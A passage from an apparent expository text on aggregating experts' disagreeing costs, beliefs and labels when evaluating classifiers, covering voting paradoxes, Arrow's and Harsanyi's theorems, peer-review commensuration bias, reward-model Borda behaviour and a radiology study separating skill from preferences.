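| Fixed number of positive labels | Share of those labels that are right | AUC |

Researchers often use other measures in practice. Flores and colleagues had a language model check 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At the two conferences outside healthcare, more than half of the papers on two-class classifiers used accuracy, which weighs both types of error equally. Researchers at the health conference favoured the AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules.

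A hospital that has already agreed on c may worry more that its patients will change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) keeps c fixed and averages over different mixes of cases instead.

### When one decision binds everyone

Clinicians can each act differently on the same probability, but a platform has to either remove a post or leave it up for everyone. Suppose three moderators have thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for removing posts that may be fraudulent. If a post has a probability of 0.25, two of them want it removed and one wants it kept. Averaging their losses as if each moderator acted alone leaves out the loss from overruling one of them. When one decision applies to everyone, the moderators' average loss is the linear measure with c set to the mean of their thresholds, and the platform still has to choose a compromise.

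Scoring as if the moderators could act separately can lead the platform to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose 1,000 posts have the same spread of probabilities as the films, and the platform is choosing between two calibrated classifiers. Classifier A gives 5% to posts with probabilities below 0.1, 27.5% to those between 0.1 and 0.6, and 80% to the rest. Classifier B gives 8.3% to posts with probabilities below 0.2 and 60% to the rest.

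| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss if each moderator could use their own threshold | 209 | 249 |
| Loss with one threshold and c = 0.2 (the median) | 82 | 72 |
| Loss with one threshold and c = 0.3 (the mean) | 103 | 83 |

Classifier A separates the posts that matter to the moderators with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6, but the platform can't act on those distinctions. Classifier B is better under either compromise. The same would be true in a hospital whose software sent patients to biopsy without a clinician deciding.

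## What happens when experts disagree about more than one trade-off?

The median threshold is a workable compromise when experts weigh only two kinds of error, because a single number describes each expert's view and puts the experts in order. Many classifiers make more than two kinds of error. For example, a program that reads chest films may miss tuberculosis, miss cancer or raise a false alarm. Describing how an expert weighs these three errors takes two numbers, even after the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The experts then no longer have a single order with a median, and a majority vote can fail to produce a ranking.

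### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose a hospital is comparing three classifiers with these error rates.

| | Missed tuberculosis | Missed cancer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Classifier B | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Classifier C | 2% | 0% | 1% |

An infection specialist who cares only about tuberculosis ranks the classifiers A, B, C. An oncologist who cares only about cancer ranks them C, A, B. A surgeon who cares only about needless biopsies ranks them B, C, A. Two of the three experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the hospital votes on two classifiers and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the classifier.

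The same thing can happen when the experts hold less extreme views. Suppose each gives a weight of 0.4 to the error they worry about most and 0.3 to each of the others. Each expert then scores the three classifiers at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, in the same order as before, so the majority preferences still form a cycle. This happens whenever the largest weight is above one-third and the other two are equal. Averaging the three experts' weights doesn't help the hospital choose, because all three classifiers then tie at 1.0.

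Cycles are fairly rare in short lists. If experts rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18 with three experts and levels off just below 9% as more experts join. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This can't be true of three options, so the result presumably concerns long lists, where cycles are much more common. Real experts don't rank at random, and a cycle becomes less likely as their views have more in common.

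### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem without creating another. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked for three things:

- **Pareto condition:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of two options depends only on how each member orders those two.
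- **No dictator:** no single member's ranking always becomes the group's.

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all three conditions.

The proof is short for rules that treat all experts alike and all classifiers alike. In the cycle above, each pair of classifiers splits the experts two to one, so a rule that looks at each pair separately must settle all three pairs in the same way. If the majority wins each pair, the result is a cycle, and if the minority wins, the cycle is reversed. The rule must therefore call every two-to-one split a tie. Suppose two experts rank the classifiers A, C, B and the third ranks them B, A, C. Then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A must rank above C because every expert prefers it. No ranking can satisfy all three conditions. Arrow's full proof drops the assumption of equal treatment and shows that the only remaining rules are dictatorships.

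Linear measures rule out some preferences, which avoids Arrow's theorem when there are only two kinds of error, because cycles can't occur. But for the three classifiers above, each of the six possible rankings follows from some set of weights. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give the order B, A, C. Arrow's theorem therefore applies in full.

Tolerating an occasional cycle doesn't help much either. Mossel showed in 2012 that if random rankings lead to a cycle only very rarely, the rule must be close to either a dictatorship or a rule that ignores the voters (recounted in Filmus, 2026, *Classification aggregation*).

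### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing scale

Arrow's rules use only rankings. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi allowed more information and reached a more positive result. He proved that if the experts and the group each minimise an expected loss, and the group respects the Pareto condition, then the group's loss must be a weighted sum of the experts' losses. If the experts use linear measures, the group's measure is also linear, and its weight for each error is a weighted average of the experts' weights.

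For example, suppose there are two kinds of error and the hospital scores classifiers with c = 0.7, which no average of the three clinicians' cost parameters (0.1, 0.2 and 0.6) can produce. A false alarm then counts as 0.7 and a missed case as 0.3, so the hospital would accept two more missed cases to avoid one false alarm. All three clinicians would reject this exchange. Even for the clinician at 0.6, the two missed cases add 0.8, while avoiding the false alarm saves only 0.6.

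Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much each expert should count, and, as with the mean threshold, the experts' choices can't settle it either. If the infection specialist, the oncologist and the surgeon count equally, the three classifiers tie. If the infection specialist counts double, A wins with the lowest score, 3, against 4 for B and 5 for C. Doubling the weight of the oncologist or the surgeon makes that expert's favourite classifier win instead.

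Each way of combining the experts' views therefore gives something up.

| Way of scoring classifiers | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority votes | A guaranteed ranking |
| Median threshold | Disagreement about more than one trade-off |
| Weighted sum of the experts' costs | Using rankings alone, since it needs a common scale of cost |
| Median of the experts' ratings | Using rankings alone, since "7 out of 10" must mean the same to everyone |
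| Borda count (points for each place) | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| One chosen expert's measure | Any say for the others |
| Accuracy, whatever the experts think | The Pareto condition |

The Borda count comes closer to satisfying independence than the table suggests. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, shows that it satisfies a weaker form, in which the choice between two options may also depend on how many other options each voter ranks between them.

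### One mapping for a thousand reviewers

Researchers have studied the median of ratings most closely in scientific peer review. Reviewers score a paper on criteria such as originality and technical quality, and then give an overall recommendation. Two reviewers can agree on every criterion and still disagree on the recommendation because they weigh the criteria differently. Researchers call this commensuration bias. The same problem arises when two experts look at the same error rates and prefer different classifiers.

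The organisers of AAAI 2013, a conference on artificial intelligence, tried to prescribe the weights. They told reviewers to give a "strong accept" to any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any. A clearly written paper could therefore qualify even if it was below average on every other criterion. Many reviewers ignored the instructions. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2021), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, proposed learning the weights from the reviews instead.

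They look for a single function f that turns criteria scores into a recommendation. Their only restriction on its shape is that higher criteria scores must never lead to a lower recommendation. If reviewer i gives paper a the criteria scores xᵢₐ and the recommendation yᵢₐ, the method chooses the f that minimises

L(p, q) = [ Σᵢ ( Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ )^(q/p) ]^(1/q).

The inner sum combines the gaps between one reviewer's recommendations and those of f, and the outer sum combines the results across reviewers. A larger p gives more weight to each reviewer's biggest gaps, and a larger q gives more weight to the reviewers who disagree most with f. Setting p = q = 2 gives ordinary least squares, while p = q = 1 adds up all the gaps.

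There is no correct answer against which to test p and q, so Noothigattu and colleagues chose them by asking for three properties. Each rules out some values:

- **Consensus:** if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, so does f. This fails when p is infinite and q = 1. Suppose two reviewers give one paper 0 and 2, and both give another paper 1. The method, with its rule for breaking ties, gives the second paper 0.5.
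- **Efficiency:** if one paper's recommendations, sorted by size, are each at least as high as another's, its result must be at least as high. This fails when q = 1 and p is above 1 but finite. If three reviewers give one paper 0, 1 and 0 and another 0, 0 and 0.5, then p = 2 gives the better paper 0.12 and the worse one 0.15.
- **Strategyproofness:** no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own view by misreporting it. This fails whenever q is above 1. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, the result is 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise it to 1 by reporting 2.

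Only p = q = 1 satisfies all three. The proof assumes that everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criteria scores. Under those conditions, the function gives each paper the median of its recommendations (the lower of the two middle ones if the number is even). The median is thus the natural compromise, as it was for a single threshold, but for a different reason. Reviewers now rate each paper on a common scale, so their preferences don't have to lie along one line.

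Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another conference on artificial intelligence. The fitted function differed from a reviewer's recommendations by 0.47 points on average, on a ten-point scale. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear effect on the recommendation. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad, so a linear measure would have misrepresented their effect.

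The conference had accepted 649 of these papers. Noothigattu and colleagues selected the same number by the median of the adjusted recommendations, and 79.2% of their selections matched the conference's, so about 135 differed. They consider their selection better because it reflects the whole community's view. But the comparison doesn't isolate commensuration bias, because the conference's decision-makers presumably also considered discussion and the text of the reviews.

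### What goes wrong when reviewers see different papers

In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) challenge both the choice of the median and the assumptions behind it. A paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 gets the same median as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8, although the second is clearly better liked. Barceló and colleagues therefore propose "consistency", which requires the second paper to score strictly higher. Any finite p = q above 1 meets this requirement. But they prove that no method whose results change smoothly with the recommendations can satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together.

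Their more serious objection is to the assumption that reviewers agree on the criteria scores. Without it, all three original properties fail for every finite p and q. Barceló and colleagues can restore consensus and efficiency by rewording them to account for the criteria scores, but not the other two. The method can also become erratic. The table follows one of their constructions, with numbers added. Three reviewers score two papers on a single criterion and then make a recommendation, both from 0 to 10.

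| | First paper: criterion | First paper: recommendation | Second paper: criterion | Second paper: recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 8 |
| Reviewer 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewer 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Reviewer 1 gives the second paper 4.9 on the criterion and recommends an 8, while the other two reviewers give the first paper a 5 and recommend a 4. No function that rises with the criterion can match both, so the method with p = q = 1 matches the two reviewers and lowers the 8 to a 4. The second paper's adjusted recommendations are then 4, 4 and 8, with a median of 4. If reviewer 1 had given the second paper 5.1 on the criterion, the conflict would disappear and the median would be 8. The median also rises to 8 if the other two reviewers give the first paper 4.8 instead of 5, so reviews of one paper can double another paper's result.

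Fitting a separate linear function for each reviewer and then combining them would remove these jumps. Barceló and colleagues show that it would also give up consensus, and they note that reviewers' real mappings do not seem to be linear.

The organisers of AAAI 2022 nevertheless used the method to "identify reviews with significant commensuration bias", according to a survey by Shah that Barceló and colleagues cite. Flagging a review is safer than replacing its recommendation, because a person can then decide whether the reviewer had a good reason.

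In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) assume that the community has an underlying function and ask how to estimate it well from limited data. A linear function needs little data, but they prove that for some rising functions the error of the best linear fit is as large as that of random guessing, up to a constant factor. Their method can fit any rising function but penalizes departures from a linear one, and they set the size of the penalty by testing predictions on reviews left out of the fit. The method does almost as well as a linear fit when the true function is linear, and it can still learn any other rising function as the data grow.

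On hotel ratings, the method removed up to 69% of the error that a better model could avoid, although this reduction was small compared with the noise in the ratings. On reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, a paper's contribution predicted its overall score far better than its soundness or presentation did. Using a simplified model of how the conference decides, Kitch and Shah estimate that removing commensuration bias would change nearly 16% of its decisions. They count every departure from the common function as bias, even if a reviewer had noticed a fatal flaw that the three criteria don't capture.

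A hospital could use either approach by asking experts to rate classifiers described by their error rates, but it would need to check that they use the rating scale in the same way. Barceló and colleagues mention a study of a radiology journal in which some reviewers ("assassins") consistently gave low scores and others ("zealots") high ones.

### Combining the labels instead of the measures

The hospital could also avoid choosing weights by combining the experts' labels into one answer key, but another impossibility theorem seems to rule this out. In *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, Maniquet and Mongin (2016) consider a group that sorts objects into at least three categories. They require that no category be empty, either in a member's classification or in the group's, and add two conditions modelled on Arrow's. Unanimity requires the group to accept any label that all members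 give an object. Independence requires the group's label for an object to depend only on the members' labels for that object. The only way to meet all these conditions is to copy the same member's labels every time.

The difficulty is easiest to see with two categories. Suppose three radiologists each find one case of tuberculosis among three films, but each picks a different film. Every film then gets two negative votes and one positive vote, so the majority vote labels all three films negative, even though every radiologist used both categories. The hospital could avoid this by choosing one radiologist's complete set of labels, for example the set that most radiologists submitted. But this breaks independence, because the label for the first film then depends on the votes on the other two.

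Later work shows that the result depends little on the details. Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues (2023), in *Classification aggregation without unanimity*, replace unanimity with the much weaker condition that each object can end up in any category. One member still decides everything, although the rule may swap the names of the categories. Their proof also covers two categories if there are at least three objects. Fioravanti (2024), in *Expert Classification Aggregation*, proves that no rule can respect unanimity while giving two specialists the final say on whether a particular object belongs in a particular category. In *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026), the group can put an object in several categories at once.

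Soft labels can avoid the dictatorship. In *Continuous Classification Aggregation*, Meng (2025) studies members who can divide an object between categories, for example 70% one and 30% another. Under conditions similar to Maniquet and Mongin's, the group's classification must be a weighted average of the members' classifications. In the example of the three films, equal weights label each film one-third tuberculosis. The thirds add up to one case, the number each radiologist found.

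### Does every category have to be filled?

The theorems depend on the requirement that no category be empty. Without it, a simple majority vote on two categories satisfies both unanimity and independence. Maniquet and Mongin defend the requirement with the example of astronomers who sort a large set of distant bodies into stars, exoplanets, brown dwarfs and other objects. The astronomers agreed on the categories beforehand because they knew such bodies exist, so no astronomer will leave a category empty.

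Test labels don't always fit this description. If 1% of patients have a disease, a random batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no cases, so an expert who labels every patient negative may be right. Experts also leave out categories they consider useless, as the most experienced radiologists did with "decreased translucency" in the study by Li and colleagues.

The requirement is more plausible when developers build a test set to contain every class. Fioravanti gives the example of a large image collection with equal numbers of cats, dogs and rabbits, where a classifier that never answers "rabbit" is clearly faulty. But the theorem requires the combined labels to fill every category for every conceivable set of expert labels, including sets that would never occur. A developer only needs a rule that works on the labels the experts actually give.

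Filmus examines a weaker requirement, that the combined labels fill every category with a probability of at least 1 − δ when the members label at random. If δ is small enough, the rule must still be close to a dictatorship, unless it almost always gives some object the same label whatever the members say. How small δ must be depends on the number of objects, and for a large test set it is tiny. Suppose three experts label 1,000 images at random as cats, dogs or rabbits, and the majority decides, with three-way splits going to the first expert. This rule is far from a dictatorship, since it overrules the first expert on 22% of images, but the chance that it leaves a given category empty is only about (2/3)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁷⁶. For a test set of this size, Filmus's theorem can therefore apply only when δ is below roughly 10⁻¹⁷⁶.

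The theorem is therefore no obstacle to majority voting on large test sets. It does point to a risk for rare categories, which can disappear from the combined labels when experts agree that a few cases exist but disagree about which ones. Developers can check for this by comparing how often each category appears in the combined labels and in each expert's labels.

### Pooling comparisons into one model

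Developers of chatbots combine preferences on a much larger scale. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model that gives every response a score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers option A to option B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

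where r is an option's score. The formula treats everyone as having the same underlying preferences plus some noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when people really do disagree and the model doesn't know who made which choice. They proved that the model ranks the options by their Borda count, here meaning the average share of people who prefer an option to each of the others.

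Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the best-fitting model gives a higher score to an option with a higher average win rate. The fit is best when, for every option, the model's predicted average win rate equals the average win rate in the data. The order of the scores must then match the order of the average win rates, because raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent.

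The same happens if a hospital pools experts' comparisons of classifiers. Suppose five experts compare classifiers A, B and C, where C is a copy of B with a few extra errors of every kind. All five prefer B to C, but three rank the classifiers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
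|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Classifier C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A beats each of the others in a majority vote, but the fitted model puts B first. It predicts that 58% of experts prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The model would have put A first if the hospital had not added C, a worse version of B that nobody would choose. The Borda count fails independence in the same way, in exchange for always producing a ranking. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common among chatbot responses because a model often words the same answer in many ways. One remedy they describe gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone then has to decide how similar responses must be to count as close.

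The result also depends on which pairs people see. In this example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the classifiers drawn for comparison. Stanford's chapter warns that developers often show some kinds of response more than others, or give different pairs to different groups of people. In those cases, it says, the link to the Borda count may not hold.

In the earlier cycle, each classifier beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. All three have a Borda count of one-half, so the model gives them equal scores. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the experts were indifferent, even though each had a clear favourite.

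### Strong preferences and hidden disagreement

Pooled comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but the reward model learns to omit the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when people's views vary around the average in the same way for every option.

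They also tested the effect of mixing two criteria in a public dataset from Anthropic. In one half of the data, people chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, one trained on the harmlessness data in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

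Their remedy is to train the model to give each response a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the people or criteria behind the data disagree. When the researchers judged responses by the bottom of their range, the model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher in only 13.4% of pairs. Its accuracy in picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Judging by the bottom of the range gives the most dissatisfied people something close to a veto, so it is also a choice about how to combine conflicting views.

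Developers can also choose a different voting rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives that correspond to rules other than the Borda count. Some developers have switched rules unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues note that many replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which leads the model to rank responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the example with five experts, this puts A first.

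Another option is to choose a classifier at random, with probabilities set so that no other classifier or mixture would beat the result on average in a majority vote. This method, called a maximal lottery, always selects A in the example with five experts and gives each classifier a one-third chance in the cycle. Halpern and colleagues report that it has the best possible guarantee against a large loss in average benefit when each person contributes one comparison. Researchers have proved that the Borda count's worst-case loss is at least about twice as large. Random choice suits a chatbot that answers millions of questions better than it suits a hospital that buys one classifier.

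A reward model can rank one response above another even when everyone who compared them preferred the other. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof of this by Ge and colleagues, which covers models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model has to fit all comparisons with the same few weights, so it may get one pair wrong to fit the rest better. A hospital that fits one linear measure to its experts' pooled comparisons runs the same risk. It can avoid this by estimating each expert's weights separately and averaging them, because a weighted average of the experts' measures always satisfies the Pareto condition.

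Separate estimates require several answers from each person, but even two can help. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly into two camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify which types of preference exist and how common each is, as long as the developers record which answers came from the same person.

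## What if experts differ in skill or belief as well as in costs?

A hospital has to know its experts' costs before it can combine them, but errors in an expert's beliefs can look like differences in costs. Even after separating the two, an analyst may find no acceptable way to combine several experts' beliefs and costs into one decision.

### One threshold with many explanations

Write logit q for the log-odds of disease, log(q/(1 − q)), and suppose an expert overstates them by the same amount b on every film. The expert labels a film positive when logit q + b ≥ logit c, which is to say when

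logit q ≥ logit c − b.

The labels depend only on the difference logit(c) − b, so collecting more labels cannot separate c from b. For example, an expert with c = 0.5 who overstates the log-odds by 1.39 (multiplying the odds by four) labels every film the same way as an unbiased expert with c = 0.2. All four experts in the table have a threshold of 0.2.

| c | How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | b | Believed odds divided by true odds |
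|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 times as bad | −0.81 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 4 times as bad | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Equally bad | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.8 | A quarter as bad | 2.77 | 16 |

Adding more experts doesn't help if they share the error. If three clinicians all have c = 0.5 and all overstate the odds fourfold, their median threshold is 0.2. The hospital would then count a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, although every clinician considers them equally bad.

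If an expert errs by the same amount on every film, their probability estimates, or their choices between confusion matrices, can help an analyst tell b from c. But an unskilled reader is more likely to overestimate the probability on some films and underestimate it on others. To separate that kind of error from costs, an analyst needs many readers, comparable patients and some record of the patients' outcomes.

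### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, had such a record for 3,199 radiologists, who read 4.66 million chest X-rays in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so assignment is close to random among X-rays from the same place and time. Differences between radiologists' labels should therefore reflect the radiologists and not their patients. The researchers counted a case as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next ten days.

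Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnose more would miss fewer cases. Lowering a threshold only turns some negative labels into positive ones. Each extra diagnosis either catches a case, which reduces misses by one, or is a false alarm, which leaves misses unchanged. The slope of misses against diagnoses must therefore lie between −1 and 0.

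Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more, about 29 for every 100 extra diagnoses (a slope of +0.29). Differences in costs alone cannot produce this pattern, so the radiologists must differ in skill, and the less skilled ones must tend to diagnose more.

Some radiologists got slightly sicker patients, which could explain part of the result, since the patients' characteristics alone predicted a slope of 0.10. But at the 44 of 104 sites where patients' ages didn't differ significantly between radiologists, the predicted slope fell to 0.02 and the actual slope rose to 0.34. The researchers also divided the patients' characteristics into ten groups and controlled for all 1,024 combinations of those groups, and the slope never came close to zero. The data on misses are weaker, because a miss goes unrecorded if the patient doesn't return to a veterans'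 facility, although the results were similar among patients who relied heavily on those facilities.

A common method in economics estimates the effect of a decision by comparing patients assigned by chance to strict or lenient decision makers. Researchers who applied this method to these data and assumed equal skill would have reached the absurd conclusion that diagnosing pneumonia, and so prescribing antibiotics, makes patients more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia.

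### Why less skilled readers diagnose more

To measure how much skill and costs each contribute, Chan and colleagues built a model of a radiologist's decision. The severity of a patient's condition follows a standard normal distribution, and the patient has pneumonia if it exceeds a cutoff v. The radiologist doesn't see the severity but a signal w, also standard normal, and the correlation α between the two measures the radiologist's skill. Given the signal, severity is normal with mean αw and variance 1 − α². The probability of pneumonia is therefore

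1 − Φ((v − αw)/√(1 − α²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A rational radiologist calls the film positive when this reaches c. Solving for w gives the weakest signal that leads to a diagnosis:

w* = [v − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(1 − c)] / α.

Skill and cost both enter the formula, so two radiologists with the same c can have different cutoffs.

On average, the radiologists behaved as if a missed pneumonia were 6.71 times as bad as a needless diagnosis (10th percentile 5.60, 90th percentile 7.91). The average corresponds to c = 0.13. Their skill averaged 0.85 (10th percentile 0.76, 90th percentile 0.93). The table applies the formula to two radiologists who both have c = 0.13. It assumes 1,000 films from patients who might have pneumonia and uses the model's estimate that 51 of them have it.

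| Skill | Films called positive | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 118 | 82 | 15 |
| 0.93 | 95 | 49 | 5 |

The less skilled radiologist has a blurrier signal, so a 13% chance of pneumonia is hard to rule out on more films. Someone who minds misses much more than false alarms should call those films positive, so the less skilled radiologist can call more films positive without being more cautious. Gentzkow says in *Missed diagnoses*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the researchers are fellows, that it takes "a very good doctor to know when not to do things".

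The relationship reverses at very low skill. A radiologist who learned nothing from the films would assign every patient the average risk of 5% and diagnose nobody, since 5% is below the 13% threshold. Few radiologists in the study were near that skill level.

An analyst who ignores skill will wrongly attribute differences in these thresholds to differences in preferences. Suppose the analyst assumes that both radiologists in the table have the average skill of 0.85 and infers their preferences from their diagnosis rates. The less skilled radiologist then appears to consider a miss 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the more skilled one 5.2 times, though the true figure for both is 6.7. This false gap is as wide as the estimated gap in real preferences between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

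Chan and colleagues then simulated what would happen if one source of variation disappeared.

| | Fall in variation of diagnosis rates | Fall in variation of miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has average skill | 39% | 78% |
| Everyone has average preferences | 29% | No significant change |

Unlike the positive slope, these shares depend on the model. Antibiotics usually make it impossible to tell whether a treated patient ever had pneumonia, so the researchers never observed false alarms and had to infer how many there were. The estimated "preferences" also include mistaken beliefs. A radiologist who misjudges their own skill sets the wrong cutoff, and the model treats this as an unusual view of how bad a miss is. The study therefore separates skill from everything else that moves the cutoff, but it does not separate beliefs from costs.

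It still roughly indicates how much a hospital could gain by agreeing on a threshold. The researchers measured the gain from several policies as a share of the difference between current practice and perfect diagnosis, using the average radiologist's costs.

| Policy | Gain |
|---|---|
| The same cutoff on the signal for everyone | −0.2% |
| The same c for everyone, with cutoffs adapted to skill | 0.4% |
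| Raise the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile of skill | 5.9% |
| Combine the signals of two radiologists | 34.8% |

The first two figures are too small to distinguish from zero, and the last is an upper bound because it assumes that two radiologists' errors are independent. The first two policies differ in their effect on less skilled radiologists. If a hospital settles on c = 0.13 and enforces it by giving everyone the same target diagnosis rate, it forces these radiologists to miss cases that they had good reason to flag. For this task, though, better reading matters far more than either policy because radiologists' costs are fairly similar.

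### Two experts who agree on a label and nothing else

Suppose an analyst knows both the probability and the costs behind each expert's label. For example, a surgeon and an infection specialist look at a film that may show tuberculosis. The surgeon is nearly sure it does but considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss. The infection specialist doubts it but considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

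| | Probability of tuberculosis | c | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.90 | 0.80 | Positive |
| Infection specialist | 0.15 | 0.10 | Positive |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.67 | Negative |

To average the costs, the analyst sets the cost of a miss at 1 for both experts. A false alarm then costs 4 for the surgeon and 0.11 for the specialist. The mean is 2.06, so the group's c is 2.06/3.06, or 0.67. The averages lead to a negative label, although both want a positive one.

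Other ways of averaging run into similar trouble, as Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The group has probabilities and values of its own, as each member does, and chooses the option with the highest expected value.
2. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values.
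3. If all members hold the same beliefs, the group holds them too.
4. The procedure satisfies the Pareto condition.

The only procedures that satisfy all four premises take the group's probabilities from one member, whatever the others believe. Averaging satisfies the first three but violates the fourth in the example.

Giving up the second premise repairs the example. If a miss costs an expert M and a false alarm costs F, the expected gain from a positive label is

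Mq − F(1 − q) = (M + F)(q − c).

Adding up these gains over the experts and dividing by their total stakes, Σ(M + F), gives a positive label when

Σ(M + F)q / Σ(M + F) ≥ ΣF / Σ(M + F).

The right-hand side is the threshold from averaging the costs, still 0.67. The left-hand side averages the experts' beliefs, weighting each expert by M + F, the total they have at stake. The weights are 5 for the surgeon and 1.11 for the specialist, so the group's probability is 0.76 and the label is positive. This rule can't overturn a unanimous label, because gains that are all zero or more can't have a negative sum.

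The drawback is that the group's belief now depends on what its members care about. If the surgeon decided the two errors were equally bad, with a miss still at 1, the surgeon's stakes would fall from 5 to 2. The group's probability of tuberculosis would then fall from 0.76 to 0.63, even though nobody had learned anything about the patient.

A hospital can avoid this problem for labels with two classes by scaling each expert's two costs to sum to 1. Everyone's stakes are then equal, the plain averages of q and c are 0.525 and 0.45, and the label is positive. This always respects unanimity, because if every q is at least as high as the matching c, the average q is at least as high as the average c. But the scaling equalises the stakes for only one kind of decision. Suppose the hospital must also decide whether to isolate the patient, and the surgeon has four times as much at stake in that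 decision as the specialist. To be sure of respecting unanimity on isolation, the same rule would put the probability of tuberculosis at 0.75. The group would then hold two different beliefs about the same patient, 0.525 for the label and 0.75 for isolation.

### Why the sum of two rational experts is not a rational expert

Mongin reaches a stronger conclusion without the second premise in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. He requires only that the experts and the group maximise expected value, that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world, and that the group respects the Pareto condition. This condition has several forms. The weak form requires the group to prefer an option when every expert strictly prefers it. The strict form also requires this when some experts prefer the option and the rest are indifferent.

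| What differs between the experts | Weak Pareto condition | Strict Pareto condition |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The group has one expert's values | Possible only if all experts share the same values |
| Values | The group has one expert's probabilities | Possible only if all experts share the same probabilities |
| Both | One expert dictates everything | Impossible |

With two experts, any difference between them is enough for the theorem to apply. With more than two, the theorem requires that no expert's probabilities (or values) are a weighted sum of the others'. Even making one expert a dictator fails the strict condition, because when the dictator is indifferent between two options, the other experts' preferences between them are ignored.

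As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto condition makes the group's expected value a weighted sum of the experts' expected values. That sum mostly reflects the surgeon's values in states the surgeon considers likely, and the specialist's in states the specialist considers likely. A group whose values are the same in every state can't produce such a sum.

For example, a patient with or without tuberculosis can suffer a complication from a biopsy or a week in isolation. The surgeon rates these harms at 4 and 1, and the specialist rates them at 1 and 4. To fill in the table, we multiply each rating by the expert's probability for the state and add the results.

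| | Complication | Isolation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has tuberculosis | 0.9 × 4 + 0.15 × 1 = 3.75 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
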